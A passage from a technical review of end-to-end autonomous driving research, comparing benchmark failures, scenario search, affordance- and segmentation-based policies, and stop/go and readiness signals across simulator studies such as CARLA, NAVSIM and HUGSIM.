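| B | 50 | 94.7 | 90.0 |

Planner B offsets its 40 extra failures with better progress and comfort in other scenes. If each trip contained 20 such scenes and failures were independent, planner A would complete 82% of trips without a serious failure and planner B 36%.

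Sural and Rajkumar counted these zeros for DiffusionDrive, a planner that adds noise to a few typical paths and then refines them. It averaged 88.1 but scored 0 on 653 of 12,146 scenes (5.4%). Their modified version, DriveSafer, cut the zeros by 48% to 340, but raised the average by only 2.2 points to 90.3. The scenes that no longer score 0 could explain the entire rise, since 313 scenes gaining 85 points each would add 2.2 points to the average.

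DriveSafer adds training penalties for leaving the road, getting too close to others and moving abruptly. While driving, it creates variations of the planner's preferred path with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions, and adds the planner's second and third choices. It checks all these paths against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then picks the safest.

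The number of scenes that scored zero because the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the number that scored zero for other reasons fell only from 205 to 186. Almost all of the gain therefore came from keeping the car on the road, which requires DriveSafer to have an accurate map and a good estimate of the car's position on it. I expect a much smaller gain in the lorry example, because the map wouldn't show the tarpaulin. Sural and Rajkumar don't report separate results for the training penalties and the explicit checks, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed.

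Better selection could still prevent other failures. Yao and colleagues calculated how a planner would score on NAVSIM v1 if it always picked its best candidate path. The planner's first choice averaged 91.9 points. The best of its top four averaged 94.5, and the best of its top 256 averaged 98.7, above the human driver's 94.8. So the planner had usually generated a good path but failed to choose it. A real car could not get all of this gain, because the calculation uses knowledge of what happens next.

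### Scenes with an aggressive driver

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and dangerous scenes in closed loop using HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs nuScenes drives in 3D and renders them from wherever the car goes. The ordinary test used 70 scenes from Boston, and the safety-critical test used 10 scenes with added vehicles that drive dangerously, for instance by cutting in. The score multiplies route completion by a measure of safety and comfort.

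| Policy | Ordinary scenes | Safety-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 22.2 | 4.5 |
| VAD | 29.3 | 16.0 |
| LTF (TransFuser with cameras only) | 41.9 | 24.2 |
| UniAD, adapted | 60.9 | 70.4 |
| VAD, adapted | 61.2 | 74.7 |
| LTF, adapted | 57.0 | 56.3 |

The original policies already did badly in ordinary scenes. UniAD completed 39% of the route on average in those scenes, and 11% when an aggressive vehicle was present.

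To adapt a policy, Lin and colleagues first altered its plans in simulation, for example by rotating them up to 10 degrees, and recorded what happened. One network then learned to correct the policy's plans. Others learned to estimate how a plan would affect collisions, route following, lane position and speed. The adapted policy generates 20 corrected plans and follows the one with the best combined estimate.

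The researchers also removed individual estimates from a version of UniAD without the correction network. Removing the collision estimate barely changed this version's score in ordinary scenes, from 60.9 to 60.8. In the safety-critical scenes, it scored 39.2 without the collision estimate, while the complete system, which also had the correction network, scored 70.4. Tests on ordinary scenes alone might have made the collision estimate seem useless.

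With only ten scenes, a single one can shift the average by up to 10 points. The two sets must also differ in more than danger, since adapted UniAD did better in the dangerous one. The adapted policies had trained in HUGSIM and the originals hadn't, but unfamiliar images probably explain little of the gain, because Lin and colleagues found that replacing real images with rendered ones hardly affected the original policies' open-loop errors.

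### Are modular and rule-based systems less fragile?

A policy that fails in 5% of difficult scenes is unsafe, but it may still be better than the alternative. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest and the Carla Leaderboard*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested the end-to-end systems TransFuser, InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive in CARLA and compared the results with their earlier tests of four modular autopilots, including Apollo and Autoware.

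CCTest generates difficult situations that a car can always handle safely. For example, a car waiting to cross a priority road may need four seconds to clear the junction. If the speed limit on the other road is 10 metres per second, the car can go only if the nearest approaching car is at least 40 metres away. The tests vary this distance around 40 metres. The autopilot under test drives both cars and always has a safe option, so any crash is its fault.

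The end-to-end systems had relatively few accidents when merging. Three of the four could not change lanes even when it was safe. InterFuser could, but 119 of its 730 runs ended in an accident. At junctions with a yield sign, all four failed much more often than they succeeded. InterFuser and MILE did well at traffic lights only because they ignored the colour of the light and drove on. This became clear in a further test in which InterFuser faced a constant red light.

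The comparison with modular systems is inconclusive. Li and colleagues write in one passage that the end-to-end autopilots had more faults overall, and in another that the overall failure rates were comparable. Both types were often too cautious when changing lanes and broke many rules at yield signs. The modular systems did better at traffic lights. The end-to-end systems tested are also well behind current ones, so even a clear result would not establish how planners from 2026 compare with modular ones.

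Sural and Rajkumar claim that simple rule-based planners easily avoid many of the failures they counted, but they didn't test one. The rule-based expert in the LEAD study drove far better than the learned policy in the withheld town, but it gets its data from the simulator and so makes no perception errors. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to connect a rule-based planner to a real perception system and run it through the same scenes as the end-to-end policy.

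### Roads marked with cones

In *An End-to-End autonomous driving model based on visual perception for temporary roads*, Su, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested only one kind of unusual situation, temporary roads. Their network plans a path from three camera images. They trained it on about 40,000 frames of town driving in CARLA and then on 7,600 frames from a road marked with traffic cones.

On a different cone-marked road in the simulator, the car's path deviated from a human driver's by 0.69 metres on average and 1.20 metres at most. If this road was 3 metres wide, like the training road, a car 1.8 metres wide would have 0.6 metres to spare on each side, so even the average deviation could be enough to hit a cone. The researchers also tested the network on a 150-kilogram tracked robot moving at half a metre per second. The robot sometimes hit cones but then returned to the middle of the road.

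The network was also trained to produce a map of nearby obstacles, which reduced the error of its planned path. It didn't compute the map while driving, so the benefit came from the additional training signal. Su and colleagues didn't test any other driving system on these roads, and their network had been trained on cones. The test therefore shows that a policy can learn to follow a temporary road from a modest amount of data, but it doesn't show how a policy without such training would drive there.

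### Searching for a policy's weaknesses

Fixed benchmarks include only the situations their designers thought of. In scenario search, software varies a situation until the policy fails. For a car that cuts in, it might vary the distance, speed, timing, weather and road. Twenty values for each of these five factors give 3.2 million combinations, so the software uses the results of earlier runs to select the next one.

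A crash alone doesn't reveal what the policy did wrong. It may have overlooked the other car, or noticed it and braked too late. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, therefore also examine the network's internal activity. For each frame of a simulated drive they calculate

$$\rho_t=\lambda_g\Gamma_t+\lambda_uU_t+\lambda_\Delta\Delta_t,$$

where the $\lambda$ are weights. $\Gamma_t$ is the share of the image evidence behind the decision that lies outside relevant areas such as the road and other vehicles. $U_t$ measures how much the output varies when the network processes the same frame several times with small disturbances. $\Delta_t$ is the change in steering, throttle and brake since the previous frame.

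SPHINX groups frames with high values into short sequences. A vision-language model classifies the driving in each sequence as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and describes the likely mistake. A language model then writes a new scenario that should provoke the same mistake. SPHINX rejects or repairs scenarios that the simulator cannot run, that are physically impossible or that break traffic rules in a way that makes a crash unavoidable. The policy trains on the remaining scenarios, and the process repeats.

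In one example, a car approached on the wrong side of the road. The original policy kept applying the throttle and hardly steered, then braked fully when it was too late. After retraining, the policy released the throttle and braked early.

| Policy | Success before retraining | After retraining with LLM-Attacker | After retraining with SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 (the PilotNet of 2016) | 22.1% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
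| TransFuser | 31.0% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

LLM-Attacker is another scenario generator, one that doesn't use the policy's internals. Do and colleagues infer from these results that the retrained policies generalise well. I don't think the results support this, because the test pooled critical scenarios from all the generators, including SPHINX. A policy trained on SPHINX's scenarios was therefore tested on the same kinds of scenario, and possibly on some of the same ones. The researchers would need to withhold whole types of hazard from training to show that the improvement carries over. RoG-DAgger's test on Fail2Drive came closer to this, and the gain there was 8 points, compared with more than 50 here.

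Search results also don't provide failure rates. If a search finds 100 ways to make a car crash, developers have 100 problems to fix, but they don't know how often any of them would occur on the road.

### Are simulated hazards realistic?

The car being tested doesn't cause every accident in CARLA. Pedestrians and cyclists can move at a constant speed regardless of what the car does, and may run into its side. Li and colleagues point out that the car often cannot avoid such accidents. They also analysed 104 accidents in ordinary traffic on CARLA's benchmarks and found that other vehicles had caused 25 of them. The CARLA score doesn't depend on who caused an accident. TransFuser came second overall even though it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

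Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveE2E* that CARLA's scenarios can differ from real traffic because people set them up by hand. They filmed 15 junctions in Beijing from above for more than 100 hours, rebuilt the junctions in CARLA and replayed 800 recorded scenes. The replayed traffic is more realistic, but it doesn't react to the car being tested. The researchers also discarded scenes with low quality scores, which depended partly on whether road users had obeyed the rules, so they may have removed some of the most dangerous behaviour.

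The failures also occur with more realistic images. *OpenLongTail* (2026) used AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, to test two of NVIDIA's vision-language-action models on rare events such as road works and unusual vehicles. Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 61.1%. Values such as 33.3% and 75.0% for single categories suggest that each category had only a few scenes, so the exact rates are unreliable.

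The objection therefore mainly affects absolute crash rates. A policy that crashes in half of a simulator's scenes will not crash in half of all dangerous situations on the road. But if it repeatedly pulls out in front of an approaching car when it could have waited, as in some of the CCTest runs, that is a real defect in its driving, even if the rendered car looks artificial.

### Do benchmark hazards stay unexpected?

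The second objection, that a hazard stops being unexpected once developers train on it, is largely right. Bench2Drive's training set includes every type of scenario in its test, and SPHINX's gains come from training on similar scenes. SimLingo's much lower success rate on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes also supports the objection.

Developers can also train a policy to maximize the benchmark score. *DriveMA* (2026) used the Waymo rater score as a reward for reinforcement learning, with the 479 frames for which Waymo had published the raters' marks, and also used the NAVSIM score as a reward. Such training is legitimate and may well improve driving, but the policy can also learn peculiarities of the score, such as the minimum of 4 points. Waymo keeps the raters' marks for its 1,505 test segments secret, which prevents developers from training on them but not from tailoring a policy to the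 scoring rules.

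## Experiments comparing direct control with structured descriptions of the scene

Benchmarks compare complete systems, which usually differ in training data, sensors and size as well as in what they compute between sensing and acting. Few experiments come close to varying only the intermediate state, and most of those date from before 2021. They tested small policies that drove slowly in simulators, so their success rates are out of date, but they still show what kinds of change a structured description can help with.

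### Driving from a handful of measurements

Affordances, the most compact kind of description, are a few measurements that directly limit what the car can do, such as the distance to the car ahead. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) trained a network to estimate 13 of them from a single image in a car racing game. These included the car's angle to the road and its distances to the lane markings and to the nearest cars ahead in up to three lanes. The game supplied the correct values for 484,815 training images, and a short hand-written program turned the network's estimates into steering and speed.

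Chen and colleagues' affordance-based system drove in the game's traffic without collisions. A network that mapped images directly to steering often hit the car in front, even on the track it was trained on. But the direct network had learned from only about 80,000 images. When Chen and colleagues trained the affordance network on a similar number, its average error for the distance to the car ahead was 8.6 metres, compared with 4.7 metres with the full data. Part of the affordance system's advantage over direct control may therefore have come from its larger dataset.

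Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, adapted the method to towns in CARLA. Their system, CAL, estimates six affordances from recent frames of one camera. Three are categorical: whether the car must make an emergency stop, whether there is a red light, and the speed limit on any sign. The other three are the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's angle to the lane, and its distance from the middle of the lane. The last two depend on the navigation command, since a car turning left must follow a different lane from one going straight.

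The simulator provided these values for about 240,000 images. Sauer and colleagues provoked rear-end collisions in a tenth of the training episodes, because normal driving would have given the network no examples of them.

### From measurements to braking and steering

DeepDriving and CAL both use the distance $\ell$ to the vehicle ahead to set a target speed,

$$v^*=v_{\max}\left(1-e^{-c\ell/v_{\max}-b}\right),$$

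where $v_{\max}$ is the highest permitted speed and $b$ and $c$ are constants that engineers tune. Suppose that $v_{\max}$ is 15 metres per second (54 km/h), $c$ is 1 per second and $b$ is 0. The target speed is then 13.0 metres per second when the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, and 7.3 when it is 10 metres away.

The formula doesn't use the closing speed, but a controller can calculate that from two successive distances. If the gap was 33 metres half a second ago and is 30 metres now, the car is closing at 6 metres per second. To match the other vehicle's speed before the gap shrinks to 12 metres, it needs a deceleration of

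$$a=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(\ell-\ell_{\min})}=\frac{6^2}{2\,(30-12)}=1\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

provided that the other vehicle keeps its speed. That is gentle braking, an eighth of the 8 metres per second squared assumed for a full stop earlier.

For steering, CAL adds the car's angle to the lane, $\psi$, to a correction for its distance $y$ from the middle:

$$\delta=\psi+\arctan\frac{k\,y}{v}.$$

If the car points 2 degrees too far to the right and is 0.3 metres to the right of the middle of its lane, the wheels should turn left to correct both errors. With $k$ equal to 1 per second and a speed of 15 metres per second, the correction for the sideways offset is 1.1 degrees. Adding the 2-degree heading error gives a steering angle of 3.1 degrees to the left. CAL also has a damping term, which makes the steering change more gradually.

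Engineers can check every step of this calculation. If the car brakes too late, they can see whether the distance or the formula was wrong.

### When the hazard is not on the list

If the slower vehicle were replaced by a tarpaulin, CAL's labels would not count it as an obstacle, because they include only cars and pedestrians. With no car ahead, the correct value for the distance would be the default of 50 metres.

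| Quantity | Slower car 30 m ahead | Tarpaulin 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to vehicle ahead | 30 m | 50 m (default) |
| Closing speed | 6 m/s | 0 |
| Emergency stop | no | no |
| Angle to lane | 2° to the right | 2° to the right |
| Distance from middle of lane | 0.3 m to the right | 0.3 m to the right |
| Braking | 1 m/s² | none |
| Steering | 3.1° to the left | 3.1° to the left |

The car keeps its speed and steers back to the middle of the lane, straight over the tarpaulin. All the measurements match the labels, so a more accurate network would not help. The network might mistake the tarpaulin for a car and brake, but its training would treat that as an error.

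Adding "any other obstacle" to the list would fix this case only if the network could recognise such obstacles early enough. CAL's emergency stop covers an area reaching 8.2 metres ahead of the front axle. A car braking fully, at 8 metres per second squared, can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 41 km/h or less. This limit didn't matter in the main tests, because Sauer and colleagues kept the car to 20 km/h or less.

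Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a gap of this kind in *Detrive*. Their network detects objects, draws a box around each one, and plans a path from the boxes and general image features. On CARLA's leaderboard it hit other vehicles 0.32 times per kilometre, compared with 1.35 for World on Rails, an earlier policy without a detector. But the detector's training data lacked suitable labels for traffic lights and stop signs. Detrive ran red lights about as often as World on Rails (0.78 and 0.79 times per kilometre), and it was the only one of the four systems compared that failed to stop at stop signs. The planner's image features could have contained the colour of a light, so the network could still have learned to obey lights, but only from the expert's driving.

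In *DeepGoal*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) object that affordances chosen by people may not suit every driving situation. Their network instead marks the part of the image where the car should go next. The training labels come from the path the driver took, so no one has to annotate the images. The system then adds obstacles of any type detected by a laser scanner and scores possible curves through the remaining space. A tarpaulin standing up from the road would count as an obstacle without having to be classified. In open-loop tests on real recordings, the resulting commands were closer to a human driver's than those of a direct-control network.

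### Affordances in an unfamiliar town

The CAL study compared CAL with a modular system and with a direct-control policy trained by imitation. The table shows the percentage of trips each completed in traffic.

| Test conditions | Modular | Direct control | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 77% | 83% | 83% |
| Training town, new weather | 89% | 82% | 82% |
| New town, familiar weather | 24% | 38% | 64% |
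| New town, new weather | 44% | 42% | 64% |

Affordances made no difference in the training town, even in new weather. In the new town, CAL's trip completion rate was over 20 percentage points higher than that of direct control. CAL also drove 26.5 kilometres per collision with a pedestrian in familiar weather, compared with 1.9 for the direct-control policy.

The affordance-based policy hit a fixed object about once every 0.36 kilometres, slightly more often than the direct-control policy. This may be because none of its six affordances measures the distance to a fixed object. Sauer and colleagues instead attribute the collisions to the car sometimes mounting the pavement in right turns and then sliding along a railing. In one type of weather, tree shadows also disturbed the estimate of the car's position in the lane, and the car drifted off the road.

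These systems differed in more than the intermediate state. CAL used several frames, which reduced the error in its estimated angle to the lane by 74% compared with the best single-frame version. It also had its own training data, a different network and a hand-tuned controller. The result is good evidence for the complete system, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the affordances.

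### Images divided into classes

Segmentation assigns each pixel of an image to a class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. It keeps much more of the scene than a list of six measurements, but removes shadows, textures and colours.

Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, described the scene with only two classes, "road" and "not road". A network trained on labelled photographs of real streets divides the image into these classes, and a second network uses the result to choose two points, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A controller then steers towards the nearer point. The second network learned from 28 hours of driving in CARLA. Its input during training was the first network's actual output, so that it would learn to cope with that network's mistakes.

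Müller and colleagues varied the policy's input and output separately. The input was either raw or segmented images, and the output was either control commands or waypoints. In an unfamiliar town and in new weather, the policy that used segmented images and waypoints did far better than direct control. Without further training, the same system then drove a one-fifth-scale truck on clear, wet and snowy roads on two continents.

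This is impressive evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can use a simple description of the scene to drive a different vehicle on real roads. However, the training data contained no other traffic, so the policy had learned to follow roads but not to avoid obstacles. The segmentation network might have labelled a tarpaulin "not road", but the policy would have had no examples of stopping for one. The segmentation network was also trained on thousands of labelled photographs that the image-based policies never received.

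Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, came closer to changing only the intermediate state. They trained policies in the video game GTA V. One policy received only images, while others also received depth, segmentation, the motion of each pixel or the true colour of surfaces. They tested the policies on 40 routes in parts of the map where none had driven before.

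On the training routes, the image-only policy did almost as well as the policy with all the extra inputs. In the new areas, the policy with the extra inputs did better, even when it had trained on only about a tenth as much driving. Training the image-only policy for longer did not close the gap. Of the individual inputs, depth and segmentation helped the most.

The extra inputs came from the game itself and were perfect, which they would never be in a real car. So the researchers repeated the test with a small network that predicted these inputs from the camera image. The policy then had only the information in the image, but it still did clearly better than the image-only policy. The advantage must therefore come from what the system learned during training.

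### Is it the structure or the labels?

Unlike the image-only policy, the policy with predicted inputs had learned from depth and segmentation labels and passed its predictions to the part that chose the action. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers would have to train a third policy on the same labels without letting it use the predictions when driving.

The network for roads marked with cones drew its obstacle map only during training, so its results suggest that labels alone can provide at least some of the benefit.

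*Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues, 2020) kept the structure the same and varied the amount of labelled data. Its policy estimates four affordances: whether a pedestrian, a vehicle and a red light are each within 10 metres, and the car's angle to the lane. After pretraining on 20 hours of unlabelled driving and training on half an hour of labelled driving, the policy completed 93% of trips in regular traffic in the training town but only 12% in a new town. With five hours of labelled driving, it completed 81% in the training town and 66% in the new one.

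So a policy can estimate the right quantities and still fail almost completely in a new town. The labels, or the greater variety of images that came with them, accounted for most of the difference there. A comparison between a structured system and direct control is therefore hard to interpret if only the structured system had labels.

### What a network learns from driving actions

The pretraining in this experiment also supports the opposing view that recorded driving can teach a network much of what it needs. Xiao and colleagues first trained a network to copy an expert's steering, throttle and braking in 50 hours of simulated driving. They then trained it further on five hours of driving labelled with affordances. A hand-tuned controller turned the affordances into commands.

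| Pretraining | New town, no traffic | Regular traffic | Dense traffic | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 37% | 10% | 18% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21% | 19% | 13% | 23% |
| Expert's driving actions | 83% | 61% | 25% | 8% |

The first three columns of results give the percentage of trips completed. Pretraining on actions raised this percentage in all three types of traffic, but pretraining on ImageNet lowered it except in dense traffic. The experiments with frozen encoders showed that broader pretraining can do much better than pretraining on ImageNet.

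The researchers also froze each network and trained a linear probe on its internal activity to detect the affordances. When the network had been pretrained on the expert's actions, the probe's F1 score was 81 out of 100 for vehicles and 75 for red lights, compared with 50 and 42 without pretraining. The network had evidently learned to recognise vehicles and red lights without labels for them. The score for pedestrians reached only 47, perhaps because they caused the expert to brake less often.

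The quality of the recorded driving also mattered. Some of the networks learned to infer which action led from one image to the next. A probe on such a network scored 66 for vehicles when the recordings came from expert driving, but 49 when they came from random driving.

These results weaken the argument that driving actions are too poor a training signal, but they don't show that affordances are unnecessary, because all the policies in the table ultimately used them. The results suggest that developers can combine the two sources, using large amounts of ordinary driving to learn general features and a smaller labelled set to give some outputs a defined meaning.

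### Maps from above and jointly trained outputs

Most structured systems since about 2021 describe the scene from above, in a bird's-eye view. Distances are easier to use in this view than in a camera image, where a nearby child and a distant lorry can appear the same size.

TransFuser is trained to predict a top-down map of the road and boxes around other road users, using labels from the simulator. Its planner produces waypoints from the features used to predict the map and boxes. NEAT, a related system, takes any location in the top-down view and predicts what is there and the direction of the next waypoint.

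A summary of this work by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that TransFuser reduced collisions by 76% compared with a system that combined camera and laser scanner data by geometry alone. The figure therefore measures the benefit of a better way of combining sensors, not the benefit of drawing a map. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on maps and similar tasks brought only a small gain, within the usual variation between training runs.

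UniAD has more intermediate outputs, including the tracks and predicted movements of other road users. VAD represents the scene more compactly, with lines for lanes and boundaries instead of a dense grid. Engineers can inspect the intermediate outputs of both systems after a failure, but neither system drives particularly well in closed loop.

| System on Bench2Drive | Driving score | Success rate |
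|---|---|---|
| VAD | 42.4 | 15.0% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| TCP | 59.9 | 30.0% |
| Drive-JEPA | 64.5 | 36.8% |

*Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists these results. TCP has no outputs for objects or lanes and uses a single front camera, yet its success rate is nearly twice UniAD's. This shows that a system with more structure doesn't always cope better, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that detecting objects makes driving worse. In the HUGSIM scenes with aggressive drivers, UniAD also scored lower than the camera-only version of TransFuser, which has fewer intermediate outputs.

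### Planning without perception labels

The Drive-JEPA study also provides the strongest recent evidence against perception labels. Its simplest version has a large encoder and a small planner, and learns to plan from human drivers' paths alone. It scored 89.0 on NAVSIM v1. The table compares it with other planners.

| Planner | Encoder | Perception labels | NAVSIM v1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | ResNet34 | no | 83.8 |
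| TransFuser | ResNet34 | yes | 84.0 |
| World4Drive | ResNet34 | no | 85.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | ResNet34 | yes | 88.1 |
| Drive-JEPA, simple version | ViT-L | no | 89.0 |

ResNet34 has about 21 million parameters and ViT-L about 307 million, so Drive-JEPA's high score is not directly comparable with the others. Among planners with the same type of encoder, which are fairer to compare, LAW and World4Drive used no object or map labels and did about as well as TransFuser. DiffusionDrive did better than all three.

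However, the planners without perception labels have another source of training. LAW and World4Drive learn to predict the features of later frames. Drive-JEPA's encoder first learned to predict the features of hidden parts of video clips, using 330 hours of driving video.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by pairing the same simple planner with different encoders. The planner scored 76.0 with a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet and 86.1 with V-JEPA 2, an encoder pretrained on general video. Further training on driving video raised the score to 89.0. An encoder from the DINO family, which had helped so much in VISTA, reached only 76.1. Good performance therefore required something beyond recorded paths, but not necessarily a set of labelled objects.

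The complete version of Drive-JEPA scores 93.7 and is trained with some structured information about the scene. It learns to predict whether each point on a possible path is on the road and on the route, and how likely a collision is. The correct answers come from replaying recorded traffic in a simulator, which requires the positions of other road users. This version also generates many possible paths and picks the best, so its 4.7-point gain over the simpler version cannot all be attributed to the prediction tasks.

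NAVSIM v1 mostly measures ordinary driving. Its training and test scenes come from the same collection of recordings, and it has no separate score for unfamiliar objects or towns. The results are good evidence that a policy can get a high average score without perception labels. They provide little evidence about how it would handle a falling load, because in Zhou and colleagues' experiment structure gave almost no advantage until the policy drove in a new area.

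### Learned planning inside a modular system

Another approach keeps most of a modular system but replaces the path planner with a neural network. In *Integrating Modular Pipelines with End-to-End Learning*, Rosero, Gomes and colleagues (2024) built a modular system and a hybrid of this kind for a CARLA competition. Both use separate modules to detect objects and control the car. The modular system plans its path from a detailed map. The hybrid's network plans without a map, using a top-down picture of the sensor data that also shows the navigation commands.

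| System | Leaderboard 1, driving score | Leaderboard 1, route completion | Leaderboard 2, driving score | Leaderboard 2, route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, with map | 41.6 | 86.0% | 1.14 | 3.7% |
| Hybrid, without map | 35.4 | 85.0% | 1.23 | 9.6% |

The hybrid covered almost as much of the route as the modular system on the first leaderboard, although it had less information. On the second, which has harder situations, it got more than twice as far as the modular system. It won its category in the 2023 competition, but both systems completed less than a tenth of those routes on average.

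When an obstacle blocked the lane, the modular system often stayed behind it, while the hybrid's learned planner found a way round in more situations but hit oncoming traffic more often. Rosero and colleagues attribute these collisions to their cautious controller, which changed speed so gradually that the car was still in the other lane when traffic arrived. In their own tests, the modules had often identified the situation correctly. They could work this out because the system's separate parts have readable outputs. But those parts also had to suit one another, because the cautious controller made a reasonable plan dangerous.

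The comparison suggests that a learned planner can be more flexible around obstacles than hand-written rules, without replacing the modules that detect the obstacles. It does not isolate the effect of learned planning, because the modular system had a map, the hybrid did not, and the two competed in different categories.

### Replacing perception beneath a fixed policy

Developers of a modular system can in principle improve its perception module without retraining the planner, because the data passed from one to the other keep the same meaning. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested whether this also works in an end-to-end system. Its perception network was trained with supervision to produce a top-down map from camera and laser data. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then acted on the network's internal features, not on the map.

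With the original perception network, the system had a driving score of 98.6. The researchers then replaced this network, kept the policy fixed and tried several ways to make the two work together. A linear adapter converts the new network's features to the old format with a single matrix. A convolutional adapter is also a single small layer, but it is trained on map labels.

| New perception network | No repair | Linear adapter | Convolutional adapter | Policy retrained |
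|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, different random start | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Different sensor arrangement | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Trained on real nuScenes recordings | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 | 35.1 |

The first row is the most revealing because exchanging the old and new networks reduced the driving score by almost two thirds, even though they drew almost equally accurate maps. The maps' average overlap with the correct map was 0.593 for the old network and 0.586 for the new one (1 would be perfect). The labels had determined what information the features contained, but not how the features encoded it, so the overlap fell to 0.203 when the researchers fed the new features into the old network's map-drawing part.

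A supervised map therefore doesn't give a system the main practical advantage of modularity unless the policy acts on the map itself, as Müller and colleagues' policy acted on the segmented image. Such a policy could still fail if a new perception network made different kinds of mistakes, but it wouldn't need the new network's features translated.

The last row may also show that labels are useful for repairs. Retraining the policy by trial and error barely improved its score, whereas the convolutional adapter restored most of it, probably because the adapter learned from map labels that identified the error at each location, while the policy had to learn from the outcome of its driving. When the sensor arrangement changed, the adapter took 0.9 hours to train, compared with 22 hours for the policy.

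All these driving scores come from one type of situation, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. Li and colleagues also knew what had changed and could collect simulator data to train the adapter. If the camera on a real car is knocked out of position during use, it may produce similarly unfamiliar features, but the car has no labelled data for correcting them.

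## Tests of readiness, progression and risk signals

An intermediate state can describe the car's own action instead of the scene. Suppose the car behind the lorry starts to change lanes to avoid the tarpaulin. A map shows where the other vehicles are, but not that the car is a third of the way across, or that it should wait for a motorcycle to pass. A readiness signal estimates whether the next action may begin or continue, a progression signal estimates how much of the manoeuvre is complete, and a risk signal estimates how likely the current course is to end badly.

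Nobody appears to have added a learned readiness or progression signal to a current end-to-end policy, changed nothing else, and tested it on unfamiliar situations. The studies below are the nearest substitutes. (In driving research, "readiness" usually means a human driver's fitness to take over.)

### A learned stop/go signal

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a direct-control policy with a stop/go signal to counter the inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped. The policy receives one camera image, a navigation command, the car's speed and its own previous commands. Its first stage estimates three values between 0 and 1, which express how far the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. Its second stage outputs steering, throttle and brake. The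 stop/go part of the training objective is the average error of the three values,

$$L_{SG}=\tfrac13\big(|\hat s_{\text{light}}-s_{\text{light}}|+|\hat s_{\text{ped}}-s_{\text{ped}}|+|\hat s_{\text{veh}}-s_{\text{veh}}|\big),$$

and counts for an eighth as much as the error in the driving commands.

The second stage receives the features that encode the signal, not the three numbers, so the signal influences the action but cannot block it.

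The table shows the percentage of successful drives in CARLA's NoCrash tests, all in the training town.

| Version | Familiar weather: empty / regular / dense traffic | New weather: empty / regular / dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, no stop/go training | 73 / 60 / 30 | 72 / 56 / 32 |
| Two stages, no stop/go training | 80 / 56 / 28 | 84 / 46 / 24 |
| Two stages with stop/go training | 98 / 90 / 50 | 90 / 88 / 52 |

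The last two versions differ only in the stop/go training, so the comparison is fairly clean. Without that training, the additional stage helped little in traffic. However, only the full version learned from stop/go labels, and those labels alone may explain part of the gain.

In the empty town, the one-stage policy ran out of time in 17 of 100 drives in familiar weather and 20 in new weather, compared with 1 and 4 for the full version. Cultrera and colleagues also report that inertia caused the one-stage policy to fail in 40% of its drives in the empty town in new weather, but that figure must be wrong because 72% of those drives succeeded.

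Red-light violations also fell, from 38% to 14% in the empty training town but only from 75% to 52% in a new town with new weather. In dense traffic in a new town, stop/go training raised the success rate only from 16% to 32%. The signal clearly changed the driving, and some of the benefit carried over to new streets, but the hazards were the same kinds as in training.

### Checks before the driving model resumes

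*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an explicit readiness test, which uses hand-written checks rather than a learned signal. The system leaves a trained driving model unchanged and adds programmed skills, such as merging into a gap or passing an obstacle. A vision-language model proposes when to use them. During a merge, for example, the driving model may steer while the skill controls the speed. Before returning control to the driving model, the system checks that the skill has finished and that the model can continue from the car's new situation.

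In one example, the car has just joined traffic at 10.9 metres per second. The driving model has a speed limit of 9.7 metres per second, so it outputs full braking. Handing control to the model immediately would make the car brake hard in moving traffic. The system instead keeps the skill in control for another 0.4 seconds, until the checks pass.

After a merge or crossing, the car must have left the area of conflict. The system also projects what would happen over the next two seconds if the car braked, held its speed or accelerated. The gap to the vehicle behind must be at least

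$$\delta=\max(0,\;D_{\text{rear}}-D_{\text{front}}),\qquad D_{\text{rear}}=0.6\,v_{\text{rear}}+0.36+\frac{(v_{\text{rear}}+1.2)^2}{8},\qquad D_{\text{front}}=\frac{v_{\text{front}}^2}{12},$$

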